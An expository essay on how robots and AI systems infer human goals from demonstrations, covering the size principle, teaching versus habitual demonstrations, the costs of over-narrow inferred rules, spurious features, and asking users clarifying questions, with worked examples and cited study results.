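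Language models have an advantage in inferring what someone wants from a choice because they know a lot about people's usual reasons. Any two options differ in many ways, and the standard statistical model for learning preferences from comparisons treats every difference as an equally plausible reason for the choice. *From Weights to Words* (2026) reports that language models reliably give sensible reasons when asked to explain a choice in words. Their knowledge of people's reasons could act as a prior against absurdly narrow goals, much as it did in the robot system of Zandonati and colleagues.

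Using a language model to infer a goal may not help when the person has no preference. According to *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), frontier models systematically fail to notice when a user's stated preferences don't settle what to do. The models in that study didn't have to infer anything from behaviour, but their error has the same form as mistaking a broad goal for a narrow one. A household robot with this weakness, told only to put a plate and a bowl on the table, might put the plate down first and report that the user wanted that order.

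## Whether the demonstrations were chosen to teach, at random or for convenience

Suppose 1,000 women each lay a table for two suppers. Two hundred of them insist on putting down the plate before the bowl, and the other 800 pick an order at random each evening. All of the 200 will start with the plate both times, and so will about 200 of the 800. An observer who has watched one of these roughly 400 women should therefore be about 50% sure that she cares about the order, which matches the answer Bayes' rule gave for the same two suppers.

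The size principle is correct when demonstrators, like these women, choose freely and evenly among the best behaviours for their goals. An observer with an accurate prior will still sometimes settle on too narrow a goal, but no more often than the observer's own probabilities imply.

The observer needs some idea of why the woman started with the plate at both suppers, because the same movements can support different conclusions. If a photographer told all 1,000 women to start with the plate, the observer learns nothing about their goals and should stay at 20%. If the woman was teaching someone to lay a table, she would probably have shown both orders if both were acceptable, so the observer should go above 50%. If she always does it the same way out of habit, the second supper adds no evidence to the first.

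### How infants judge the source of a sample

Even infants seem to consider how examples were chosen. Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010), in *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, showed 15-month-olds a box of blue and yellow balls. An experimenter took out one or more blue balls and squeezed each one to make it squeak. She then gave the infant a yellow ball, which didn't squeak, and the researchers recorded whether the infant squeezed it. Infants should squeeze the yellow ball if they think all the balls squeak, but not if they think only the blue ones do.

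Let f be the fraction of balls in the box that are blue, and let q be the prior probability that the experimenter is deliberately picking balls that squeak. If all the balls squeak, n blue balls in a row have a probability of fⁿ whether or not she is picking squeaky ones. If only the blue balls squeak, the probability is 1 if she is picking squeaky ones and fⁿ if she is picking at random. The likelihood ratio in favour of "only blue balls squeak" is therefore

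(q + (1 − q)fⁿ) / fⁿ.

The table shows this ratio with q = 1/2, except in the last row, where q = 0 because the balls fell out when the experimenter shook the box.

| Balls in the box | What the infant saw | Ratio for "only blue" | Infants who squeezed the yellow ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 blue, 4 yellow | Experimenter takes out three blue balls | 1.7 | 80% |
| 4 blue, 12 yellow | Experimenter takes out one blue ball | 2.5 | 82% |
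| 4 blue, 12 yellow | Experimenter takes out two blue balls | 8.5 | 47% |
| 4 blue, 12 yellow | Experimenter takes out three blue balls | 32 | 33% (38% in a repeat) |
| 4 blue, 12 yellow | Three blue balls fall out of the box | 1 | 76% |

The last two rows are the most informative because the infants saw the same three balls from the same box and drew different conclusions. Boredom with squeezing doesn't explain the results either, since 82% of infants still tried the yellow ball after the experimenter took out one blue ball and squeezed it six times.

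This formula assumes that the experimenter picked the whole sample in one way, whereas in Navarro and colleagues' formula each example separately may or may not be a draw from the concept. If the same 50% uncertainty applied to each ball separately, three blue balls would give a ratio of about 16 instead of 32.

The results don't show whether infants work out for themselves how the balls were chosen. A model in which infants assume the experimenter is picking squeaky balls, unless they see otherwise, fits almost as well (a correlation of 0.92, against 0.97 with q at 1/2). The close fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Davis and Marcus (2014), in *The Hypothesis Space in Gweon, Tenenbaum, and Schulz (2010)*, count more than 7,560 sets of hypotheses that would have made an equally reasonable Bayesian model of the experiment. But the difference between picking and shaking doesn't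 depend on any model, though each group had only about 16 infants.

### Showing and doing

The experimenter might also have been trying to teach the infant which balls squeak. A teacher prefers behaviours that make her goal clear over others that also fit it. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of teaching someone the concept "even numbers". The sequences 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202 are equally probable as random draws, but a good teacher would choose the second.

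Their model has three steps. It starts with a person who is only doing the task, such as a Boltzmann demonstrator. An observer who assumes this applies Bayes' rule in the usual way. The teacher then anticipates that observer's conclusions and favours behaviours that would lead to the right one:

P(observer infers g | ξ) ∝ P(ξ | g, doing) × P(g)

P(ξ | g, showing) ∝ P(observer infers g | ξ)ᵗ

The exponent t measures how carefully the teacher chooses. When t is zero she behaves randomly, and as t grows she settles on the most informative behaviour. A learner who knows she is teaching can add a fourth step and apply Bayes' rule to the second formula instead of to ordinary behaviour.

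In an example adapted from *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019), a robot watches a woman walk to a door and has to work out whether it may walk on the grass. Two equally good routes lead to the door, one over pavement and one over grass, and she takes the pavement. The narrow goal is to reach the door without stepping on the grass, and the broad goal is to reach it by either route.

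If she is just walking, one walk on the pavement favours the narrow goal by 2 to 1, as the size principle implies. With equal priors, the robot is then two thirds sure that the grass is forbidden. If she is teaching and the grass is allowed, walking on it would make an ordinary observer certain that it is allowed, while taking the pavement would leave the observer only one third sure. With t at 1, she chooses each route in proportion to those probabilities, so she takes the pavement a quarter of the time. If the grass is forbidden, she always takes the pavement, so one walk on it favours the narrow goal by 4 to 1. With t at 2 the ratio is 10 to 1, and it grows without limit as the teacher becomes more careful.

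The robot may not know whether she is teaching, but she can show that she is by taking a detour. Suppose she walks right up to the lawn and then follows its edge to the door. Someone who was just walking would do this only by mistake. To an ordinary observer who allows for mistakes, the detour favours the narrow goal by the same 2 to 1 as the pavement, because a person with one good route instead of two makes any particular mistake about twice as often. A perfectly careful teacher who doesn't mind the extra distance would therefore have no preference between the two routes.

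| Route | Just walking, grass forbidden | Just walking, grass allowed | Teaching, grass forbidden | Teaching, grass allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Across the grass | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Round the edge | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

Suppose the robot thinks there is only a 10% chance that she is teaching. Her taking the pavement then favours the narrow goal by 0.95 to 0.45, or about 2.1 to 1, which is hardly more than before. Her taking the detour rules out the broad goal, because only a teacher with the narrow goal would go that way. If people who are just walking occasionally take the detour too, say one time in 100 when the grass is forbidden and one in 200 when it is allowed, the detour still favours the narrow goal by about 13 to 1.

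People do change their behaviour in roughly this way. In one of Ho and colleagues' experiments, 58 people crossed a grid in which each of three colours of tile was either safe or lost them points. Those who knew a learner would watch them visited a greater variety of safe colours and went back over more squares they had already crossed, 1.38 times on average compared with 0.10 for people who were just doing the task. An ordinary program for inferring rewards learned more accurately from the people who were teaching, even though it was designed for demonstrators who were just doing the task.

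Most of these detours ruled out goals that were too narrow. Someone who walks over an orange tile shows that avoiding orange is not part of the goal. A good teacher with a broad goal will therefore tend to show variety, so a lack of variety is stronger evidence of a narrow goal when it comes from a teacher. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) apply similar reasoning to a toy with several parts that might do something. A child who sees someone trying parts at random learns nothing about the parts that person didn't try. If a teacher demonstrates one part and stops, the child has some reason to think the others do nothing.

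In a later paper, *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) showed the recorded walks to new participants, who judged which colours were safe. Their odds of being right were about 1.5 times higher for walks meant to show the colours than for ordinary ones. Telling participants that the walker was trying to communicate raised the odds by a factor of only 1.14. In a second task, where the walkers conveyed how certain tiles worked, telling participants about the walker's intent made no detectable difference. So the benefit came mostly from better demonstrations rather than the learner's assumptions about them.

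The assumption may matter more for infants. *Communication in Action* also reanalyses an experiment by Király and colleagues in which an adult turned on a light by touching it with their head. The narrow goal is to turn the light on with the head, and the broad goal is to turn it on by any means. When the adult had spoken to the infants first, they copied the head movement more often if the adult's hands had been free than if the adult had been holding a blanket. When the adult hadn't spoken to them, there was no detectable difference. This makes sense if the infants thought the adult who spoke to them was teaching, because a teacher with free hands who only wanted to show them that the light should be on would have used a hand.

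Teaching can also help when both parties are machines. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, used simulated robot arms that arrange three blocks in 35 possible ways. Suppose the red and green blocks are close together and the goal is to have the blue block next to the green one. The demonstrator can avoid ambiguity by moving the green block to the blue one, because moving the blue block to the green one would also put it near the red block.

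To encourage demonstrations that reveal the goal, the researchers gave the teaching program an extra reward whenever it could infer its own goal from what it had just done. They then tested it in 500 situations where one outcome could satisfy two different goals. An ordinary teaching program's demonstrations of the two goals had the same outcome 64% of the time, compared with 9% for the program trained with the extra reward.

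Some learners were trained in the same way, with a reward for inferring their own goals from their own behaviour. The next table gives the share of goals the learner inferred correctly multiplied by the share it could carry out.

| Teacher and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Only the teacher specially trained | 0.31 | 0.76 |
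| Only the learner specially trained | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Both specially trained | 0.62 | 0.82 |

With few demonstrations, training the learner helped more than training the teacher. But the learner had no model of the teacher, so these gains didn't come from assuming that the demonstrations were meant to teach. The teacher also told the learner whether each guess was right, which a person who only demonstrates a task may not do.

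### When the learner wrongly assumes teaching

Suppose now that the woman is allowed to walk on the grass, isn't teaching anyone, and happens to take the pavement, as she does half the time. A robot that assumes she is teaching with perfect care wrongly becomes certain that the grass is forbidden. The opposite mistake, taking a teacher for someone who is just walking, is milder, because it leaves the robot two thirds sure that the grass is forbidden when it should be certain.

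Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds whenever the person and the robot share a payoff, such as the accuracy of the robot's inference. A literal robot assumes that people are just doing the task, and by definition no robot does better with people who really are. A teacher chooses her behaviour to help the literal robot, so it does at least as well with her as with someone who is just doing the task. Therefore, a literal robot paired with a teacher never does worse than a robot that assumes it is being taught, paired with someone who is just doing the task.

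Milli and Dragan tested both robots on demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile task. Even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot inferred the safe colours slightly more accurately than the robot that assumed it was being taught, though the difference was not statistically reliable. This result does not fit the reasoning above, which implies that a robot that assumes it is being taught should do best with a real teacher.

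Part of the reason is that people vary. Only 70% of the volunteers who were asked to teach fit the model of teaching better than the model of doing. But when that mixture was simulated, the accuracy of the robot that assumed it was being taught fell only to 90%, still no lower than the literal robot's. The volunteers must therefore also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan didn't identify. A further complication is that people who teach real robots adapt their teaching to the robot's errors, according to *Teaching is a Process* (2026).

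*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) defends the teaching-minded robot. In its example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At one stage, the next block must go beside the stack for the first shape, but can go either beside it or on top for the second. The person wants the first shape and puts the block beside the stack.

This doubles the odds of the first shape for a literal robot that assumes an optimal demonstrator. A robot that started out 25% sure of that shape is now only 40% sure, so it still finishes the second one. The person could not have prevented this at that point. Here the size principle narrows the possible goals too little. A robot that assumes the person is teaching reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top, so it builds the first.

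Lazarski and Fisac argue that this makes the robot easier to steer whether or not people intend to teach. That seems right for someone who knows how the robot will interpret each move. But a person who wants the second shape and casually puts the block beside the stack will now get the first, whereas the literal robot would have built the second.

### Ten suppers in one kitchen

In most demonstrations, people do a task the way they usually do it, with whatever is within reach, rather than choosing actions to teach or deciding afresh each time. Suppose a woman lays the table on ten evenings and starts with the plate every time. If she chose the order afresh each evening, each observation doubles the odds that the order matters, giving a likelihood ratio of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. But if she picked up a habit years ago that was equally likely to go either way, that one accident determined the order on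 all ten evenings. Under the broad goal, where order doesn't matter, ten plate-first evenings then have a probability of 1/2, and the ratio is 2.

Programs that infer goals usually ignore the possibility that demonstrations are not independent. For instance, *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) assumes independence and multiplies the demonstrations' likelihoods. If each of Shah and colleagues' six table-setters had a fixed habit of placing two items in a particular order, all their demonstrations together should favour a false rule about that order by at most 2⁶, or 64 to 1.

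An observer who doesn't know whether the woman has a habit can give that possibility a prior too. Let h be the probability that a habit fixed the order if she doesn't care about it. The probability of n plate-first suppers under the broad goal is then h/2 + (1 − h)/2ⁿ. The next table shows how ten such suppers change the belief of an observer who starts out 20% sure that the order matters.

| Prior probability of a habit (h) | Likelihood ratio after ten suppers | Probability that the order matters |
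|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 99.6% |
| 1% | 168 | 98% |
| 10% | 20 | 83% |
| 50% | 4 | 50% |
| 100% | 2 | 33% |

The ratio can never exceed 2/h, however many suppers the observer watches. Even a small chance of a habit therefore greatly weakens the evidence from a long run of identical demonstrations. With h at 10%, the observer starts with a 72% probability that the woman doesn't care and chooses freely, and an 8% probability that she doesn't care but has a habit. After ten suppers, the first probability has fallen to 0.3% and the second has risen to 17%. The observer is now almost certain that she isn't choosing at random, but more identical suppers will hardly help tell a habit from a requirement.

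An indifferent woman may have a habit she doesn't always follow. If the observer thinks she might start with the plate any fraction of the time, and considers every fraction equally likely, the probability of n plate-first suppers under the broad goal is 1/(n + 1). The ratio is then 11 after ten suppers and 101 after a hundred. Belief still moves towards the narrow goal, but far more slowly than if the ratio doubled with each supper.

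People seem to underestimate habits. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) showed 264 adults a map on which someone walked home from work by the shortest route, either twice or eight times. A new shortcut then opened. Only 6% of those who had seen two walks and 14% of those who had seen eight predicted that the person would stick to the old route. Yet in virtual-maze studies that the researchers cite, most people missed half of the new shortcuts after nine repetitions.

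The obvious remedy is to watch different people. If ten women each lay the table once and all start with the plate, separate habits can't easily explain it, and the ratio returns to 1,024. With five women and two suppers each, the ratio is 32 if each woman simply repeats her own habit. But the women may share a habit because, for example, they learned from the same teacher. In *Belief revision in a micro-social network* (2020), people distinguished independent opinions from opinions based on shared evidence, so they may also be able to allow for shared habits.

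Swapping the contents of the cupboards can also help. If the woman starts with the plate only because the plates are in the nearer cupboard, she should then start with the bowl, and one such supper rules out the narrow goal. If she still starts with the plate, convenience becomes a less likely explanation, though she may be doing so out of habit.

As with patterns of error, the observer can't allow every possible account of how the demonstrations were chosen, because any goal would then fit under some account. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) gives an extreme case: someone who perfectly maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who perfectly minimises its opposite. The paper therefore explores limiting assumptions, such as that the demonstrator is close to optimal and plans the same way in similar surroundings. For the woman in the kitchen,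 the observer could consider only free choice, teaching and habit, though it may be quicker to ask her whether the bowl can go first.

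## What it costs to act on a goal that is too narrow

Suppose a robot has watched the woman lay the table and wrongly concluded that the plate must go down before the bowl. When its turn comes, it puts down the plate and then the bowl. She only wanted both on the table, so the robot has achieved her goal despite its mistake about the order.

Shah and colleagues note that extra ordering rules over-constrain their program's table-setting task but don't lead to incorrect behaviour. This is because every behaviour that satisfies the narrow goal also satisfies the broad one. The opposite mistake is worse, because a robot that ignores a real ordering rule and picks an order at random will break the rule half the time.

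A goal that is too narrow is harmless only as long as the robot can still follow it, doesn't apply it to anyone else, and is right that everything the goal permits is acceptable. Even then, following it may take extra effort.

### Obeying a rule that is probably false

Suppose the plates are in a far cupboard, so putting the plate down first takes the robot two extra minutes. If it starts with the bowl and the woman does care about the order, she spends ten minutes laying the table again. Let p be the robot's probability that the order matters. Starting with the bowl then adds 10p minutes on average, so putting the plate down first takes less time overall whenever p is above 0.2.

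At a p of 0.3, the rule is probably false, but the robot should still obey it, because ignoring it would lose 3 minutes on average. Overconfidence also doesn't change the decision here. After ten plate-first suppers, an observer who ignores habits is much surer that the order matters than one who allows for them, but both assign it a probability above 0.2, so both should put the plate down first.

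Now suppose p is 0.6 and a guest has already put the bowl on the table, so the plate can't go first. A robot that acts only on the most probable goal can't achieve it whether or not it adds the plate, so it has no reason to finish setting the table. A robot that uses the whole posterior would add the plate, because that satisfies the broad goal, which has a probability of 40%. It would do so even if that probability were 1%.

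This assumes that someone who cares about the order would find a late plate no worse than a missing one. With prohibitions, doing nothing may be the safer failure. Suppose a robot has a parcel to deliver, the paved route to the door is closed, and the robot isn't sure whether it may cross the grass. If failing to deliver has a loss of 5 and crossing forbidden grass has a loss of 10, the robot should cross only if the probability that the grass is forbidden is below 0.5. The robot needs these losses as well as the posterior to decide, and a demonstrator who never breaks a rule doesn't show how bad breaking it would be.

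*Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) compares several ways of acting on a posterior over rules. One satisfies only the most probable rule. Another satisfies as many rules as possible, however improbable. A third, called minimum regret, maximises the total probability of the rules it satisfies. In one of the paper's examples, two compatible rules have probabilities of 5% and 15%, and a third rule that conflicts with both has 80%. A robot that satisfies as many rules as possible follows the first two and breaks the third, while a robot that minimises regret follows the third and breaks the first two.

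They tested these ideas on a table with eight items, using a posterior that the earlier program had learned from 30 demonstrations. The posterior contained 25 possible rules, and the true one was only the fourth most probable. The table below shows the results of 20,000 simulated attempts with each method.

| Rules the robot tried to satisfy | Correct tables | Different orders used |
|---|---|---|
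| The most probable one | 9,920 | 10,215 |
| The three most probable | 19,987 | 4,882 |
| The four most probable | 19,995 | 4,253 |
| All 25, weighted by probability | 19,997 | 1,962 |

On a real robot arm, the first method laid 12 tables out of 20 correctly, and the other three laid all 20 correctly.

The most probable rule failed here because it was too broad: it left out an ordering that the task requires, so the robot got that ordering wrong about half the time. Planning over the whole posterior solved this by making the robot more restrictive. Obeying an extra rule carries no penalty in this task, so the robot obeyed improbable rules too, and used fewer than 2,000 of the 6,720 acceptable orders. Planning this way therefore protects against missing rules and impossible ones, but not against unnecessary ones. It requires nothing more from the user, but the planner must track 3,025 combinations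 of progress through the rules instead of 193.

### When the task changes

A rule that is harmless in one task can be a serious problem in the next. Someone who shows a robot how to make a sandwich may never go near the sink. If the robot concludes that the sink is forbidden, it can still make sandwiches but won't be able to wash up.

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) explains how a program can learn a constraint that is too strict. The method has two competing parts. The first searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward under the current constraint, and the second searches for the constraint that this behaviour violates most compared with the expert's behaviour. Programmers commonly add some randomness to the first part, so it has some chance of going everywhere. The second part then does best by forbidding every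 place the expert never went.

They prove that a robot using a constraint learned this way can do at least as well as the expert at the original task. The extra amount by which it violates the true constraint shrinks towards zero with enough rounds of training. But this guarantee doesn't cover a new task, where the robot may need to go somewhere the expert had no reason to visit.

One remedy is to learn a single constraint from demonstrations of several tasks. Watching a person wash up shows the program that the sink is allowed, which it could not learn from any number of demonstrations of making sandwiches. This approach requires the user to demonstrate more tasks and the program to know the reward for each.

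Even then, the program may not find the exact constraint. Kim and colleagues' proof that it can requires as many suitably different experts as there are combinations of situation and action. For a nine-by-nine grid with four possible moves from each square, that would be 324 experts. Kim and colleagues therefore aim for safe and effective behaviour instead of finding the exact constraint.

### When the robot judges other people

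A robot that checks other people's tables will object to any acceptable order that its rule leaves out.

Shah and colleagues suggest that one use for inferred rules is monitoring how others carry out a task. Their program learned a false rule, that the fork must go down before the spoon, which excludes half of the 6,720 acceptable orders for the eight items. A robot that followed this rule would never lay a table wrongly, but if people chose evenly among the acceptable orders, it would flag half of their correct tables as wrong. If it also required the knife before the glass, it would flag three quarters of them.

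The robot would seldom have objected to the volunteers, who rarely broke the fork rule, but it would have objected more often to people with different habits.

The threshold of 0.2 doesn't apply to judging others either. If there is a 30% chance that a rule holds, it is sensible for a robot to take two minutes to obey it, but a robot that tells someone off for breaking it will be wrong seven times in ten.

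In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) showed three-year-olds an adult who performed an action without saying or doing anything to suggest a rule. The children inferred one anyway, and some enforced it when other people "broke" it. The size principle may not explain this, since the children may have assumed that adults usually do things the right way. Either way, the observer holds other people to a rule that only the observer believes in.

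### When the goal rests on an accidental feature

Suppose a table has three large cubes and several small ones, and the only red cube is a large one. Someone who wants a large cube of any colour happens to take the red one. "Take the red cube" allows one choice and "take a large cube" allows three, so the demonstration favours the first goal by 3 to 1.

On this table, the narrow goal "take the red cube" is harmless only because the red cube is large. On another table the red cube may be small, and the robot will then take something the person doesn't want. "Take the large red cube" would be a safer mistake. The robot couldn't satisfy that goal on the second table, but the goal would never lead it to take a small cube.

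Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested what happens when colour and size always go together in training. Their program learned a reward function from comparisons between a simulated robot handling a larger cube and one handling a smaller cube, with the larger cube always preferred. In the picking task, the larger cube was also always red, so "larger" and "red" permitted the same choices, and even an observer who applied the size principle perfectly couldn't tell them apart.

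The researchers then swapped the colours. When the program received numerical descriptions of the scene, its accuracy at predicting which behaviour was preferred fell from 98% to 54%. When it learned from images, its accuracy fell from 83% to 17%. This is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the image-trained version was relying mostly on colour.

They tried two remedies. One was to add tasks, such as pushing, in which the larger cube was blue. The other was to attach a reason, "the cube is larger", to each comparison and train the program to base its preference on the part of its internal representation that matched the reason. The next table gives the results for picking from images.

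| Training | Accuracy with the original colours | Accuracy with the colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 83% | 17% |
| Two tasks, no reasons | 87% | 17% |
| Four tasks, no reasons | 87% | 53% |
| Two tasks, with reasons | 98% | 71% |
| Four tasks, with reasons | 98% | 96% |

Varied tasks helped, but with only two tasks the program seems to have learned a separate colour for each. Reasons helped more, and combining them with varied tasks nearly solved the problem. Every version included the instruction to handle the larger cube, so stating the goal in words was not enough unless training also tied the preference to those words.

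Giving a reason takes little effort, and users may not need to do it every time. With numerical descriptions and two tasks, accuracy after the swap was 82% when every comparison had a reason and 78% when only a quarter did. However, a program supplied these reasons and they were always correct, while people's reasons will sometimes be vague or wrong.

Systems that don't infer goals from demonstrations also pick up accidental features. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning to use web search for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. The factual questions came with a particular pair of formatting tags. Given a mathematics question with those tags added, the agent searched the web.

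In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot learned to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. Most horizontal pulls in the demonstrations were against a white background, so the robot's choice of pull came to depend on the background. One program traced the robot's failures to those demonstrations and rebalanced the training data, after which the robot succeeded 84% of the time. Another program, which compared failed and successful attempts, attributed the failures to the stacked book. Rebalancing requires no new demonstrations, but someone has to notice that the robot is failing, and the existing data must include enough counterexamples.

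Instructions can also direct a program to the right features. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm delivers a mug near a table, a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers describe the scene. A language model reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks which numbers matter. During training, the program randomly changes the others and penalises the reward function if its output changes. A method that received the instruction only as an extra input needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well.

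The language model sometimes marked the wrong numbers, so deleting the supposedly irrelevant ones worked badly. The penalty still allowed the program to use them.

When the user said only "Stay away", a language model compared the demonstration with the shortest path to work out what the user wanted to avoid. Its suggestions included the correct instruction 76% of the time. The user has to say something with each demonstration, but it doesn't have to be precise.

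### Asking about doubtful cases

Users can also show the robot what not to do, but this is a slow way to correct a goal that is too narrow. In the eight-item table example, the true rule forbids 33,600 of the 40,320 possible orders, and adding "fork before spoon" raises this to 36,960. If someone demonstrates a mistake by picking uniformly at random from the forbidden orders, the size principle favours the true, broader rule, but each mistake that breaks both rules favours it by only 36,960 to 33,600, or 1.1 to 1. One correct table with the fork before the spoon favours the narrower rule by 2 to 1, so it takes about seven labelled mistakes to cancel it.

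A single acceptable table with the spoon first would show that the robot's goal is too narrow, provided the user never makes a mistake. The robot can check by laying the table that way and asking the user whether it is all right.

In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020) built a robot that does this. In their example, it is 70% sure that the user's only requirement is a bowl on the table, and 30% sure that the user wants a plate followed by a bowl. Without further information, it would put down the plate and then the bowl, which satisfies either rule. To find out more, it puts down only the bowl and asks whether the result is acceptable. In general, the robot picks the behaviour whose probability of being acceptable is closest to 50%.

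In simulations, researchers gave a robot two demonstrations, followed by either answers to its questions or the same number of extra demonstrations. Both made the robot about equally confident, but the answers brought its beliefs closer to the true rule. The researchers suggest that repeated identical demonstrations had made it confident of rules that were too narrow.

They then asked 27 people to teach a real robot to lay a table. Each person gave two demonstrations and judged three of the robot's attempts. In the final tests, the robot never laid a table incorrectly, although it had ranked the true rule as most probable for only 16 of the 27 people. It could still do the task correctly because it planned over its whole posterior rather than only the most probable rule. The method requires the user to watch complete attempts, some of which may be wrong, and assumes that every judgment is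 correct.

The behaviour the robot is least sure about isn't always the most useful one to ask about. In the example with the far cupboard, a robot that knew the answer would spend the two minutes only if the order mattered, so its average loss would be 2p. The next table compares this with the average loss from the best choice the robot can make without asking.

| Probability that the order matters | Best cost without asking | Cost with the answer | Minutes saved per supper |
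|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The answer is most valuable at 20%, where the robot is fairly sure that the order doesn't matter but acting on that belief is still too risky. Over a hundred suppers the answer would save 160 minutes, so asking is worthwhile even if the question is a nuisance.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot requests extra demonstrations and names the feature it is unsure about, such as the distance to a laptop. In a study of twelve people guiding a real arm, the learned reward led to slightly better behaviour after these requests (+0.021 on a normalised scale). Behaviour got slightly worse when the robot asked for demonstrations without explanation (−0.018) or first showed what it had learned so far (−0.016).

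The gain depended on using a separate beta for each feature. Without separate betas, the result after an explanation was −0.017. The explanations didn't measurably reduce the effort of teaching. Five people preferred them, five preferred watching the robot first, and two preferred no guidance.

This method would probably not correct a goal that the robot inferred too narrowly because of a person's habit. The robot treats features that vary a lot between demonstrations as doubtful, and assumes the person was attending to those that hardly vary. If the woman always starts with the plate out of habit, the order never varies, so the robot has no reason to ask about it.

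Asking also doesn't help much if the right goal isn't among the candidates. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to estimate how likely a person would be to say something under each of several goals. It includes a candidate called "Unspecified", which stands for a person with no stated goal. If the person's words fit this candidate best, the program proposes new goals. For example, if it is considering only cocoa and noodles and the person asks for something refreshing, it should look for other possibilities. The user has to hold a conversation, though in the experiments language models played the user.
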